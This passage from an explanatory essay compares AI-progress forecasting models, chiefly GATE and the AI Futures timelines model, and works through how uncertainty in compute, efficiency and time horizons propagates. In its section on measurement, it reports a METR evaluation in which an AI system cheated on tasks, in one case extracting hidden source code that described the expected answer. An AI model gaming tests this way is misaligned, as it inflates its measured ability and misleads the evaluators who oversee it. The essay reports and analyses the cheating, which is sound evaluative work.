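With the default χ of 4 and *a*_Q of two years, adding chips equal to half the existing stock in one year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and adding chips equal to the whole stock costs 10 times.

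The planner can also pay for research. Software efficiency *S*, the amount of useful work done per operation, grows according to

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=\theta\,S^{-\phi}R^{\lambda}\times\frac{\log S_{\max}-\log S}{\log S_{\max}-\log S_0}$$

where *R* is research spending. Hardware efficiency follows an equation of the same form. In the paper λ is 0.14 and φ is 0.32 for software, so doubling the spending raises the growth rate by about 10%, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by about 20% because the easier ideas have gone. The last factor slows progress near a ceiling, set by default at 10,000 times the 2025 level for software. Epoch AI calls this ceiling highly speculative. Better software improves every existing chip, while better hardware improves only new ones. Multiplying *S* by the chips' operations gives effective compute.

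Effective compute then determines the share of tasks that AI can automate. The planner spends some of it on training and the rest on running trained systems, and running a system for longer can partly make up for less training. At the default settings this counts as up to about 300 times more training compute. If *C* is the largest training run, adjusted in this way, the share automated is 10% until *C* reaches about 10^30.6 operations, and from there

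$$f=0.1+0.9\times\frac{\log_{10}C-30.6}{36.5-30.6}$$

until *C* reaches 10^36.5 and AI can do everything. Each tenfold increase automates about 15% more of all tasks. The end point comes from Cotra's report and the idea of a gap between the two points from Davidson's.

The paper gives the end-point requirement a range of 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a factor of 100 million. A run equivalent to 10^33 operations would automate 47% of tasks at the default setting, 14% at the top of the range and all of them at the bottom.

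Harder tasks also need more compute to run. Matching one human worker for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. At the start, 10^28 operations a year are available, enough to run about 300 million digital workers on a task of medium difficulty but only 10,000 on the hardest.

The last step is output, which depends on labour and capital:

$$Y=A\,L_{\text{eff}}^{\,0.65}K^{0.35},\qquad L_{\text{eff}}=\left(\int_0^1 \ell_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

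Here ℓ_i is the human and digital labour on task *i*, *K* is capital and *A* is a constant. The default ρ of −0.65 means that tasks depend on one another, so unlimited labour on some of them doesn't give unlimited output. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect.

The next table shows how strong the bottleneck is in an economy where people initially do every task, AI then supplies unlimited labour for some of them, and capital stays fixed.

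| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers can't change tasks | Output if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |

By default, GATE lets workers move freely between tasks. The planner can then spend part of the extra output on chips and research, which automates more tasks. AI systems in GATE do not do research themselves, so automation leads to further automation only through this spending. Productivity outside AI stays constant.

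### What GATE projects

Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), reported that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the post was published. During automation, the simulated economy grew at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. In most runs, enough effective compute accumulated to automate most tasks within two decades.

Potlogea and Ho, two of the model's builders, examined its default run in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). In that run, world output grew by 23% in 2027, a figure they consider extremely unlikely to be right. Growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and it passed 30%, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI had automated 50 to 70%. The optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, because full automation would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that the world's workers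 earn each year.

They then added three frictions: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research and so invest less in it, investors doubt full automation is possible, and displaced workers can't change tasks. With all three, growth was 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation. The first two frictions together cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

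That is still around $16 trillion a year, while Epoch AI puts actual compute spending at the start of the simulation at about $200 billion. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, though they can't identify its main cause and acknowledge that investors may see faults in the model. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model's defaults, because they make the planner certain that every task will eventually be automated, and no real investor has that certainty.

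The uncertainty that the friction adds is also one-sided, because the simulated world always follows the most favourable case the user lists, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Suppose a user gives a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of tasks, 30% that it can automate at most 80%, and 20% that it can automate them all. The planner invests cautiously for a while and then learns that full automation is possible. A user who wants to see automation stall has to remove full automation from the list.

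### Limits and reviews

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, and considers the model more reliable for general patterns than for numbers. The software that searches for the planner's best choices can fail for some settings, so Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the inputs slightly and check whether the result persists.

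The paper lists other limitations of its model. The model leaves out data, which may run short, and assumes that AI can do physical work without anyone having to build robots. Both choices make automation too fast. The model also leaves out AI's effect on general scientific research, which makes growth too slow. A single planner replaces competing companies, so there are no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones. Effective compute is also a simplification, because a method that reduces the compute needed for an existing ability may not help create a new one.

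Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, wrote a generally favourable review that Epoch AI published. He praised the distinction between software, which improves all chips, and hardware, which improves only new ones. His only real disagreement was with describing digital workers as labour that accumulates. He thought algorithms, software and specialised equipment accumulate instead. He called the fixed ρ a significant limitation for follow-up work to address. As AI improves, a system that makes an experienced worker more valuable might come to replace that worker, and he thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed. He also asked what would happen if the trends now treated as exponential were the early part of S-shaped curves that later flatten. Because AI companies bear little of the risk their systems create, he did not think it obvious that they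 do too little research.

Golub's point about ρ matters because the table of bottlenecks depends almost entirely on ρ. If workers do not move to other tasks, automating half of all tasks doubles output when ρ is −0.65 but raises it by only 25% when ρ is −2. Potlogea and Ho report that much stricter bottlenecks typically did not prevent large accelerations in their simulations, but those bottlenecks were also constant over time.

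Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared GATE with the earlier models of Davidson and of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. He thought GATE better represented how companies earn money from automation and invest it in more chip factories.

### The AI Futures Project's timelines model

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues became widely known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025. They replaced the forecasting model behind it in December 2025 and updated their forecasts in 2026. The new model measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures these horizons on software tasks.

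The calculation first extends the horizon as effective compute grows, until AI could do all of an AI company's coding. Automated coding speeds up research, which raises software efficiency. Later systems also judge which experiments are worth running, a skill the team calls research taste. The feedback therefore comes from faster research, rather than from money as in GATE. Compute growth is set outside the model, so higher revenue doesn't buy more chips.

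To produce a range of dates, the team runs the model many times, drawing new parameter values each time. The parameters include the current doubling time of the horizon, how much harder or easier each further doubling becomes, the horizon needed to automate coding, and how much improvements in AI speed up research. The team sets the distributions from data where it can and from judgement elsewhere. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland use different distributions and publish separate forecasts. In its April 2026 update, the team put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

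The best-known criticism concerned the 2025 version. A physicist who writes under the name titotal objected in June of that year to one of the curves that the team had used for the time horizon, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The times form a shrinking series with a finite sum:

$$t_{\text{total}}=\frac{t_1}{1-0.9}=10\,t_1$$

If the first doubling takes 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months wherever it starts. A system that starts with a one-hour horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 27 months, and one that starts with a one-minute horizon gets there after 33 months. With a constant doubling time, starting 60 times lower would delay that date by two years instead of six months. The choice of curve had therefore largely determined the date before any data were used. titotal also argued that the curve fitted the historical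 record badly.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the accelerating shape. He argued that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. He also argued that an AI that could do anything a person can do would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. This is a good argument that doublings must speed up at some stage, but it doesn't show that they have started to or that 10% is the right rate, and the forecast date depends on both.

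The new model deals with part of the problem by making the horizon depend on effective compute instead of the calendar, and by sampling the change in difficulty between doublings. But sampling covers only the curves that the model's equation can produce. Damage functions have the same weakness at 6 °C of warming, where the choice of equation matters more than the fit to the data.

| Treatment of uncertainty | GATE | AI Futures model |
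|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Nothing in the default run | Growth of the horizon, horizon needed to automate coding, effect of AI on research |
| Left to the user | Training requirement, returns to research, ρ, frictions, investors' beliefs | The same parameters, in an interactive version |
| Fixed | Form of the equations, constant productivity outside AI | Form of the equations, no link from revenue to compute |

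GATE also offers ready-made bundles that set parameters to their 5th or 95th percentile together. Epoch AI names four settings as the most important: the training requirement, the range of compute over which automation rises, and the returns to hardware and to software research. If the four are independent, the chance that all lie beyond their 95th percentile is about 1 in 160,000.

### When the last link feeds the first

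In the climate chain, the economy at the end has only a weak effect on the emissions at the start, and this effect reduces errors. A world that suffers more damage than expected is poorer and so emits a little less. In AI, the end of the chain has a strong effect on the start and amplifies errors, because better systems earn revenue that buys compute and also help design their successors.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on compute. A forecaster expects each dollar to bring in $3 of revenue, and the company to spend all its revenue on compute for the next round. Each dollar actually brings in $2.

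| | Forecast | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue after round 1 | $30 billion | $20 billion | 1.5 |
| Revenue after round 2 | $90 billion | $40 billion | 2.25 |

An equivalent error in climate sensitivity would make the projected warming 1.5 times too high, but the error would not compound. In the AI forecast, the forecaster uses the same wrong number in every round, so the errors are perfectly correlated and multiplying them is correct. Independent errors of the same size would have combined to a factor of about 1.8 after two rounds.

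The company in this example reinvests everything. More generally, let *r* be the percentage by which a round's input rises when the previous round's result rises by 1%. An error of a factor *e* in each round then grows after *n* rounds to

$$e^{\,1+r+r^2+\cdots+r^{\,n-1}}$$

When *r* is 0.5, a 1.5-fold error grows to 1.8-fold after two rounds and never exceeds 2.25-fold. When *r* is 1 or above, the error grows without limit. The same threshold determines whether progress can sustain itself. Above 1, each improvement causes a larger one in the next round, but below 1 the improvements shrink and die away unless people add money or effort from outside.

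Cunningham and colleagues reported evidence in September 2026 that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. If they are right, errors in today's forecasts still grow with each round but approach a limit. The finding applies to current systems, and *r* could rise as AI takes over more of the research.

For software, GATE's documentation gives a return to research of 1.25 and cites estimates from 0.5 to 3. Growth accelerates if the value stays above 1, so the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The 1.25 refers to research labour. Extra money buys proportionally less research because salaries rise, and the paper's exponents for spending, 0.14 and 0.32, give a ratio of only 0.44. Which figure applies depends on whether AI systems do the research themselves or only earn the money to pay for it.

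## A worked example: tracing uncertainty through an AI forecast

A chain with two inputs is enough to show how errors combine in an AI forecast. The example in this section is an illustration, not a prediction. It uses published estimates for the past and one assumption about the future, that the growth of training compute slows down. It then estimates how fast the time horizon of the best AI systems would grow, and how uncertain that figure is.

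Suppose the time horizon *H* depends on training compute *C* and algorithmic efficiency *A*:

$$H\propto (C\times A)^{\beta}$$

*C* × *A* is effective compute, and β is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. If compute multiplies by *c* each year and efficiency by *a*, the horizon multiplies by

$$h=(c\,a)^{\beta}$$

With a β of 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon 10 times longer.

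### The three inputs

The growth of training compute is the best known of the three. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at about fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. METR (2026) found that the time horizon doubled every 131 days among systems released since 2023. The example rounds this to four months, or eightfold growth a year.

Efficiency is much harder to estimate. Researchers define it by the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so efficiency triples when that compute falls to a third. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found a threefold gain each year for pre-training, the stage in which a system learns from a huge body of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 standard tests into one capability scale and found a sixfold gain a year, with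 estimates ranging from 1 to 50 times.

That range is so wide because of how the calculation works. Ho and colleagues took families of systems that a developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and measured how steeply capability rose with the logarithm of compute. If *k* is that slope and Δ*b* is the yearly gain in capability that extra compute doesn't explain, efficiency multiplies each year by

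$$a=e^{\Delta b/k}$$

Their average *k* of 0.168 and Δ*b* of 0.297 give a factor of about 6. Meta's Llama 2 family has a slope of 0.20 and gives a factor of 4, while its Llama 3.1 family has a slope of 0.12 and gives one of 20. If compute does less to raise capability, better methods must account for more of the progress, so a lower estimate of the slope always comes with a higher estimate of efficiency.

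The highest figures instead measure how much less compute later developers needed to match a capability that someone had already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, found a median gain of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of almost 60-fold. Results for individual capability levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and one commenter argued that a method with such scattered results was unreliable. When the author left out two systems that the commenter suspected of distorting the figures, the median stayed at 16-fold but the average fell to 44-fold.

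Catching up is also easier than advancing. Developers who follow can use distillation, in which a small system learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent's capability with 3% of the training compute. After surveying the estimates, the article's best guess for efficiency is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The example below uses yearly gains of 3, 6 and 31 times, where 31 is the midpoint of 16 and 60 on a logarithmic scale. For the leading systems, 31 is probably too high, but including it shows how much a large error matters.

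### Fitting the chain to the past

The first step is to choose β so that the chain reproduces the growth that METR observed:

$$\beta=\frac{\ln 8}{\ln(5a)}$$

If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold and β is 2.08 ÷ 2.71, or 0.77. If efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold and β is 0.61. If efficiency grows 31-fold, β is 0.41.

The second step is to let compute growth slow to twofold a year while efficiency keeps improving at its old rate. Twofold is an assumption, but a slowdown is plausible. According to Epoch AI, total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the top companies have outpaced this by taking a growing share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely. Developers have also trained for longer, which Epoch AI says accounts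 for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expects training runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

The table gives the yearly growth of the time horizon for three paths of compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | β fitted to the past | Compute grows fivefold | Compute grows twofold | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.77 | 8.0 times | 4.0 times | 2.3 times |
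| 6 times | 0.61 | 8.0 times | 4.6 times | 3.0 times |
| 31 times | 0.41 | 8.0 times | 5.5 times | 4.1 times |

If compute keeps growing fivefold, the efficiency estimate doesn't affect the forecast, because any error in it produces an opposite error in β. If compute grows more slowly, the errors don't fully cancel, but a tenfold disagreement about efficiency changes the forecast by only a factor of 1.4. Uncertainty about past compute growth matters even less. With efficiency at sixfold, assuming that compute grew fourfold instead of fivefold raises the forecast from 4.6 to 5.1, and assuming sixfold growth lowers it to 4.2.

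### What happens when β and efficiency vary separately

Now suppose an analyst treats β and efficiency as independent uncertain inputs and draws each at random from its list. Some draws will pair a β from one row of the table with an efficiency from another. The next table gives the horizon's yearly growth for every pair, with compute growing twofold. Bold figures mark the pairs that fit the past.

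| | β = 0.41 | β = 0.61 | β = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 3 times | 2.1 | 3.0 | **4.0** |
| Efficiency grows 6 times | 2.8 | **4.6** | 6.7 |
| Efficiency grows 31 times | **5.5** | 12 | 24 |

The range is now 2 to 24 instead of 4.0 to 5.5. Most of the extra width comes from combinations that don't fit past growth. With fivefold compute growth, the pair in the bottom right corner would have made the horizon grow 48-fold a year and the pair in the top left corner threefold, but the observed figure was about eightfold. The analyst added the variances of the two inputs and left out their negative covariance.

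The errors in β and efficiency would still offset each other if an analyst measured β directly and inferred the efficiency from it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a β of 0.454 from two families of systems. With that β, efficiency would have to grow almost 20-fold a year if the horizon grew eightfold and compute fivefold. The paper's own estimate of efficiency growth is only 3.5-fold, with an interval of about 2 to 37. It is lower mainly because the paper uses the slower horizon trend since 2019.

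### Whether AI has a shortcut like TCRE

The cancellation resembles the one behind warming per tonne of carbon, where several links are uncertain but their combined effect is known well enough to use directly. The AI version would relate the horizon to training compute alone, skipping effective compute and the need to estimate efficiency. In the example, the horizon grows eightfold while compute grows fivefold, which gives an exponent of ln 8 ÷ ln 5, or 1.29, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the horizon about 20 times longer.

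Whitfill and colleagues provide the best argument for such a shortcut. They assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that the compute for experiments grows in step with the compute for training. Algorithmic progress therefore slows whenever compute growth does. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they estimate that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

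If compute growth slows to twofold a year, the shortcut gives horizon growth of 2.4-fold a year (2 to the power 1.29), well below the chain's lowest figure of 4.0. After three years, the horizon would be about 15 times longer under the shortcut and 62 to 165 times longer under the chain. Whether efficiency depends on compute therefore matters far more to this forecast than how fast efficiency has been growing.

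Some evidence suggests that the gains from better algorithms depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the MIT FutureTech research group, found that most of the gains in pre-training efficiency over the past decade came from innovations that help more as compute increases. In experiments reported by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design with a small amount of compute and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much. But the experiments used far less compute than real training runs and left out post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a system's behaviour and skills.

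Other evidence suggests the opposite. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. In November 2026, METR reported that test scores for Anthropic's systems had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to AI systems helping with research. A shortcut fitted to Anthropic's record before October 2025 would have predicted only about half the progress that followed. This result covers only one company, though, and Globaia, a data site, reports that adding other companies' systems lowers the 1.9 to 1.4.

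The cancellation in the carbon case comes from physical processes in the land, oceans and air, and climate modellers have checked it by running many different emissions paths through their models. In the AI example, it comes from fitting two unknowns to one observed trend. Compute and efficiency have grown together throughout that trend, so we can't tell from it what happens to one when the other slows. The exponent of 1.29 is useful for projecting a continuation of the trend, but a forecaster who expects compute growth to change can't rely on it as a climate scientist relies on TCRE.

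### The trend depends on the years included

Even the observed trend depends on the starting date, and METR's revised results give three different doubling times. For each one, the table shows the yearly growth rate, the refitted β and the resulting forecast, with efficiency growth held at sixfold.

| Systems included | Doubling time | Horizon growth | Fitted β | Forecast if compute grows twofold |
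|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 0.38 | 2.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 0.57 | 4.1 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 0.84 | 8.1 times |

The forecast now varies threefold, much more than it did across the efficiency estimates. Every row also uses the same past growth rates for compute and efficiency, although both rates probably differed between the periods.

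A longer record usually gives a better estimate, unless the underlying process changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024 and finds a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons from October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts, so they now spend compute differently. If this shift caused the acceleration, the trend since 2024 better describes current methods, but it rests on fewer systems and a short period. It isn't yet clear from the data whether the faster pace will last or was a one-time gain.

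### When the measurement is uncertain too

The horizons in this example are the task lengths at which a system succeeds half the time, and they depend on which tasks METR chooses. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes for one version of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, although the systems had not improved. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

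Scoring can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system that cheated more often than any other public system METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
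| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to 18 months of progress at eightfold growth a year. If efficiency grows sixfold, the choice between fivefold and twofold compute growth changes the horizon by a factor of about 5 after three years, and by a factor of 24 only after five to six years. So for the next few years this forecast depends more on the starting point than on the path of compute, much as natural fluctuations matter more than emissions scenarios in the early decades of a regional climate projection.

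The comparison is a little unfair, because few people would count stolen answers as real ability. But excluding the cheating still gives a horizon six times as long as counting it as failure, which is a bigger difference than the compute path makes over three years.

Cheating rates differ between systems, so the scoring error also affects the trend and therefore β. An error that affected every system equally would shift all the horizons together and leave their growth unchanged. The size of the effect can be roughly calculated from two systems. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and a line from there to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 implies yearly growth of 5-fold, 9-fold or 13-fold, depending on the scoring rule. With sixfold efficiency growth and twofold compute growth, the forecasts are 3.2-fold, 4.9-fold and 6.5-fold. Two points are a poor basis for a trend. METR fits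 its own trend to many systems, so one doubtful score has less influence.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes a path for compute, so it leaves out the uncertainty about investment. It also leaves out the feedback from better systems to revenue and research, which would make the errors grow from year to year. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the research feedback is already substantial.

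β may not be constant either. Whitfill and colleagues found signs that the horizon responds less to compute as compute increases. When they allowed for this, the projected slowdown in compute delayed a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. The opposite is also possible if long tasks require few skills beyond those needed for medium ones, as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has argued.

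The efficiency term includes everything other than training compute, such as better data and post-training. The example also ignores the compute used to run a system, although a system that can work on a problem for longer may complete longer tasks. METR's tasks come from software and research engineering, where developers can check answers easily and have concentrated much of their effort.

The chain stops at the time horizon. To estimate the economic effect, a forecaster would have to work out which jobs consist of tasks that a system with a given horizon can do, how often the system must succeed before firms trust it, and how quickly firms would change the way they work. A 50% success rate is far too low for many uses, and horizons at 80% reliability are shorter. Relative to the past trend, the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues projected delays a one-month horizon by four years at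 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%.

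## Which climate practices AI forecasters could adopt

In the worked example, one assumption about whether better algorithms depend on more compute changed the three-year forecast by a factor of 4 to 11. Climate modellers often face disagreements like this and have developed routines over several decades for finding the causes. AI forecasters already use simple versions of some of these routines. Others would require either an agreed unit of capability or data that only AI companies hold.

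RAND, the American research organisation where Robert Lempert developed robust decision making, has made the fullest case for borrowing climate practices. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They found that single teams or individuals had built most of the influential models, and that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. They want these models to face scrutiny "comparable to that applied in climate modeling". They also want governments to use forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, instead of relying on one predicted date.

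According to this review, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did its primary drafting. Researchers supplied the outlines, corrected the drafts and checked every reference, because the drafts sometimes cited papers that did not exist. They saw no consistent bias in the errors. Even so, the review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and three such organisations made the models that wrote most of its text. Readers have reason to check its facts against the original sources, but they can judge its recommendations by the arguments.

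### Shared scenarios

Several organisations have written scenarios for AI. One of them, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, learned from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways to place AI within wider patterns of governance and inequality. It started with 25 factors and kept nine that it could treat as yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster. From the 512 possible combinations, CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. *The future of AI* presents the five resulting scenarios, which range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

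Official bodies have since published their own AI scenarios. The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths for AI progress. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five futures as a shared baseline for all government departments.

| | CFG | Hobbs and colleagues | Government Office for Science |
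|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | April 2025 | October 2025 | 2026 |
| Number of scenarios | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| What varies | nine yes-or-no conditions | nine abilities, scored 1 to 5 | six uncertainties, scored 1 to 5 |
| Slowest case | large training runs disappoint and progress stalls in 2028 | progress stops at about the level of late 2025 | progress slows after 2028, with systems well beyond those of 2026 |
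| Probabilities | none | none | none |

The slowest case in the OECD paper is a halt in AI progress, which the paper treats as plausible. None of the five official British futures includes a halt, so a department that tests its plans against all five has not tested them against that case.

A forecasting model needs yearly figures for investment and chip supply and a list of the policies in force, and none of the three sets provides all of these. CFG's comes closest. Its largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest, and then growth slows. Even the fastest rate is below the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. CFG expects shortages of electricity, chips and data, and it cites an Epoch AI estimate that runs of 10^29 operations will probably be feasible by 2030. Reaching that level from CFG's 2024 starting point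 of 4.6 × 10^26 requires growth of only about 2.5-fold a year. But if fivefold growth continued, training runs would reach it in 2028, and scenarios meant to cover the possibilities should include that path.

The feedback from AI revenue to investment is harder to handle, because it is much stronger than the feedback from climate damage to emissions, which climate scenarios can ignore. If GATE had to follow the same fixed path of compute as the AI Futures model, it would lose the feedback it was built to study. If each model calculated its own path, their results would differ for too many reasons at once. Modellers could run each scenario both with a shared path and with each model's own, much as groups that start from emissions are asked to run the newest climate scenarios both ways.

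### Comparing models link by link

AI forecasters could run several models on the same inputs, as Rose, Diaz and Blanford did for the social cost of carbon. AI forecasters already criticise one another's models, and the exchange between titotal and Eli Lifland led to improvements, but critics usually examine one model at a time. Sarma and colleagues ask for a public, side-by-side record of the assumptions in each leading AI forecasting model, which would be a first step towards running the models together.

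Two AI forecasting models can produce the same date and still differ at every link in the chain of assumptions behind it. In both of the invented models below, training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 6 times | 2 times |
| Further growth in effective compute needed to automate coding | 1,000,000 times | 10,000 times |
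| Years needed if compute grows fivefold | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Years needed if compute grows twofold | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Years needed if compute stops growing | 7.7 | 13.3 |

Comparing the models link by link shows that they disagree about efficiency by a factor of three and about the requirement by a factor of 100, and that their headline dates match only on one path of compute. Someone who compared only the dates would take the match as mutual support.

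A real comparison could begin with spending, chips and effective compute, which several models already calculate. Comparing capability would be difficult, because there is no agreed way to convert GATE's share of automated tasks into the AI Futures model's time horizon. The modellers would have to choose a few observable abilities, such as completing a software project that takes a person a month, and report when each model predicts AI will have them.

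### Replaceable modules

Users can change the parameters of GATE and the AI Futures model, but economists can't replace an equation in them, as they can in modular models of the social cost of carbon. A modular design would help most with the link from AI capability to economic effect. Sarma and colleagues find no model of this step with validated parameters, and they think computer scientists are poorly equipped to build one. The evidence they collect is mixed. American factories took two to four decades to gain much productivity from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, and the programmers may still have been learning to use them. Labour economists are better placed to weigh such findings, and a separate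 module would let them do so without rebuilding the compute forecast.

Modellers would first have to agree what passes from one module to the next. Along with a list of tasks that AI can do, this should include how often the system succeeds and what it costs to run, because an employer needs to know both. Feedback between modules also makes them harder to swap. GATE's planner decides how much to invest this year by looking at all future output, so a new output equation changes investment from the first year and modellers have to solve the whole model again. The model could instead assume that investors look only a few years ahead, which would make the modules easier to swap and is probably closer to how investors behave.

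Algorithmic efficiency will be the hardest module to open to outside specialists. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, so outsiders can estimate progress only from the results. A modular model would at least confine that guesswork to one module.

### Testing against the past

AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. In an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Shorter-term forecasts give better evidence. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on standard AI tests. Both AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress. The AI experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

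Modellers can also test an equation on years they left out when fitting it. Starting from GPT-4's time horizon in March 2023, METR's doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 would give a time horizon of about 2.5 hours by February 2026. The Government Office for Science reports that the best systems had reached about 12 hours by then, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of nearly five. Even this test favours the equation, because the doubling time includes data from after 2023, which a forecaster at the time didn't have.

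That test covers one quantity over three years. METR's series starts with systems from 2019, while climate modellers have temperature records from the nineteenth century and evidence from the last ice age.

Tests also become less useful over time. GPT-3 scored about 43% on a general-knowledge test called MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and human experts score around 90%. Many leading systems have since scored in the high 80s, so the test can no longer measure progress. Some of the gains may not be real. When researchers deleted one of the answer options, GPT-4 supplied it 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Test-makers can write new questions every month or keep them private, as several organisations do, but comparing scores over ten years then means joining many short series of scores.

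AI forecasting also has no constraint like the conservation of energy. If the oceans warm in a climate model, the heat must come from somewhere, and a modeller can check that the amounts match in any year of the simulation. In a model of AI progress, if a test overstates capability, the error raises the estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and the model still fits the past data perfectly.

Forecasters could begin by scoring models on the links they can observe. Next year's chip spending and largest training runs will be known soon enough to show which models' forecasts are too high. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and hope to use the results to give better forecasters more weight, but they warn that skill at short-range questions may not carry over to distant, vaguer ones. A good score would therefore be much stronger evidence for a model's early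 links than for its AGI date.

### Confidence ratings and fixed levels of capability

Sarma and colleagues come close to a confidence scale for AI. They rate how robust six signals are:

| Rating | Signals |
|---|---|
| High | growth of compute, capital investment, the move towards earlier dates |
| Medium | whether scaling laws, which relate compute and data to performance, continue to hold |
| Low | specific dates for AGI, forecasts of economic impact |

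The ratings describe the evidence, as the IPCC's confidence levels do. They show how consistent and independent it is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

Adopting the IPCC's full rules would prevent most AI forecasters from publishing probabilities. The rules reserve probabilities for findings with high confidence, so low confidence in specific dates would rule out statements such as "a 50% chance by 2035". Stephen Schneider's objection applies here too, since readers who get no probability will make up their own. It would be more useful to publish both a probability and a confidence rating, and to define low confidence as an expectation that the forecast will change a lot. Past forecasts support such a warning. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

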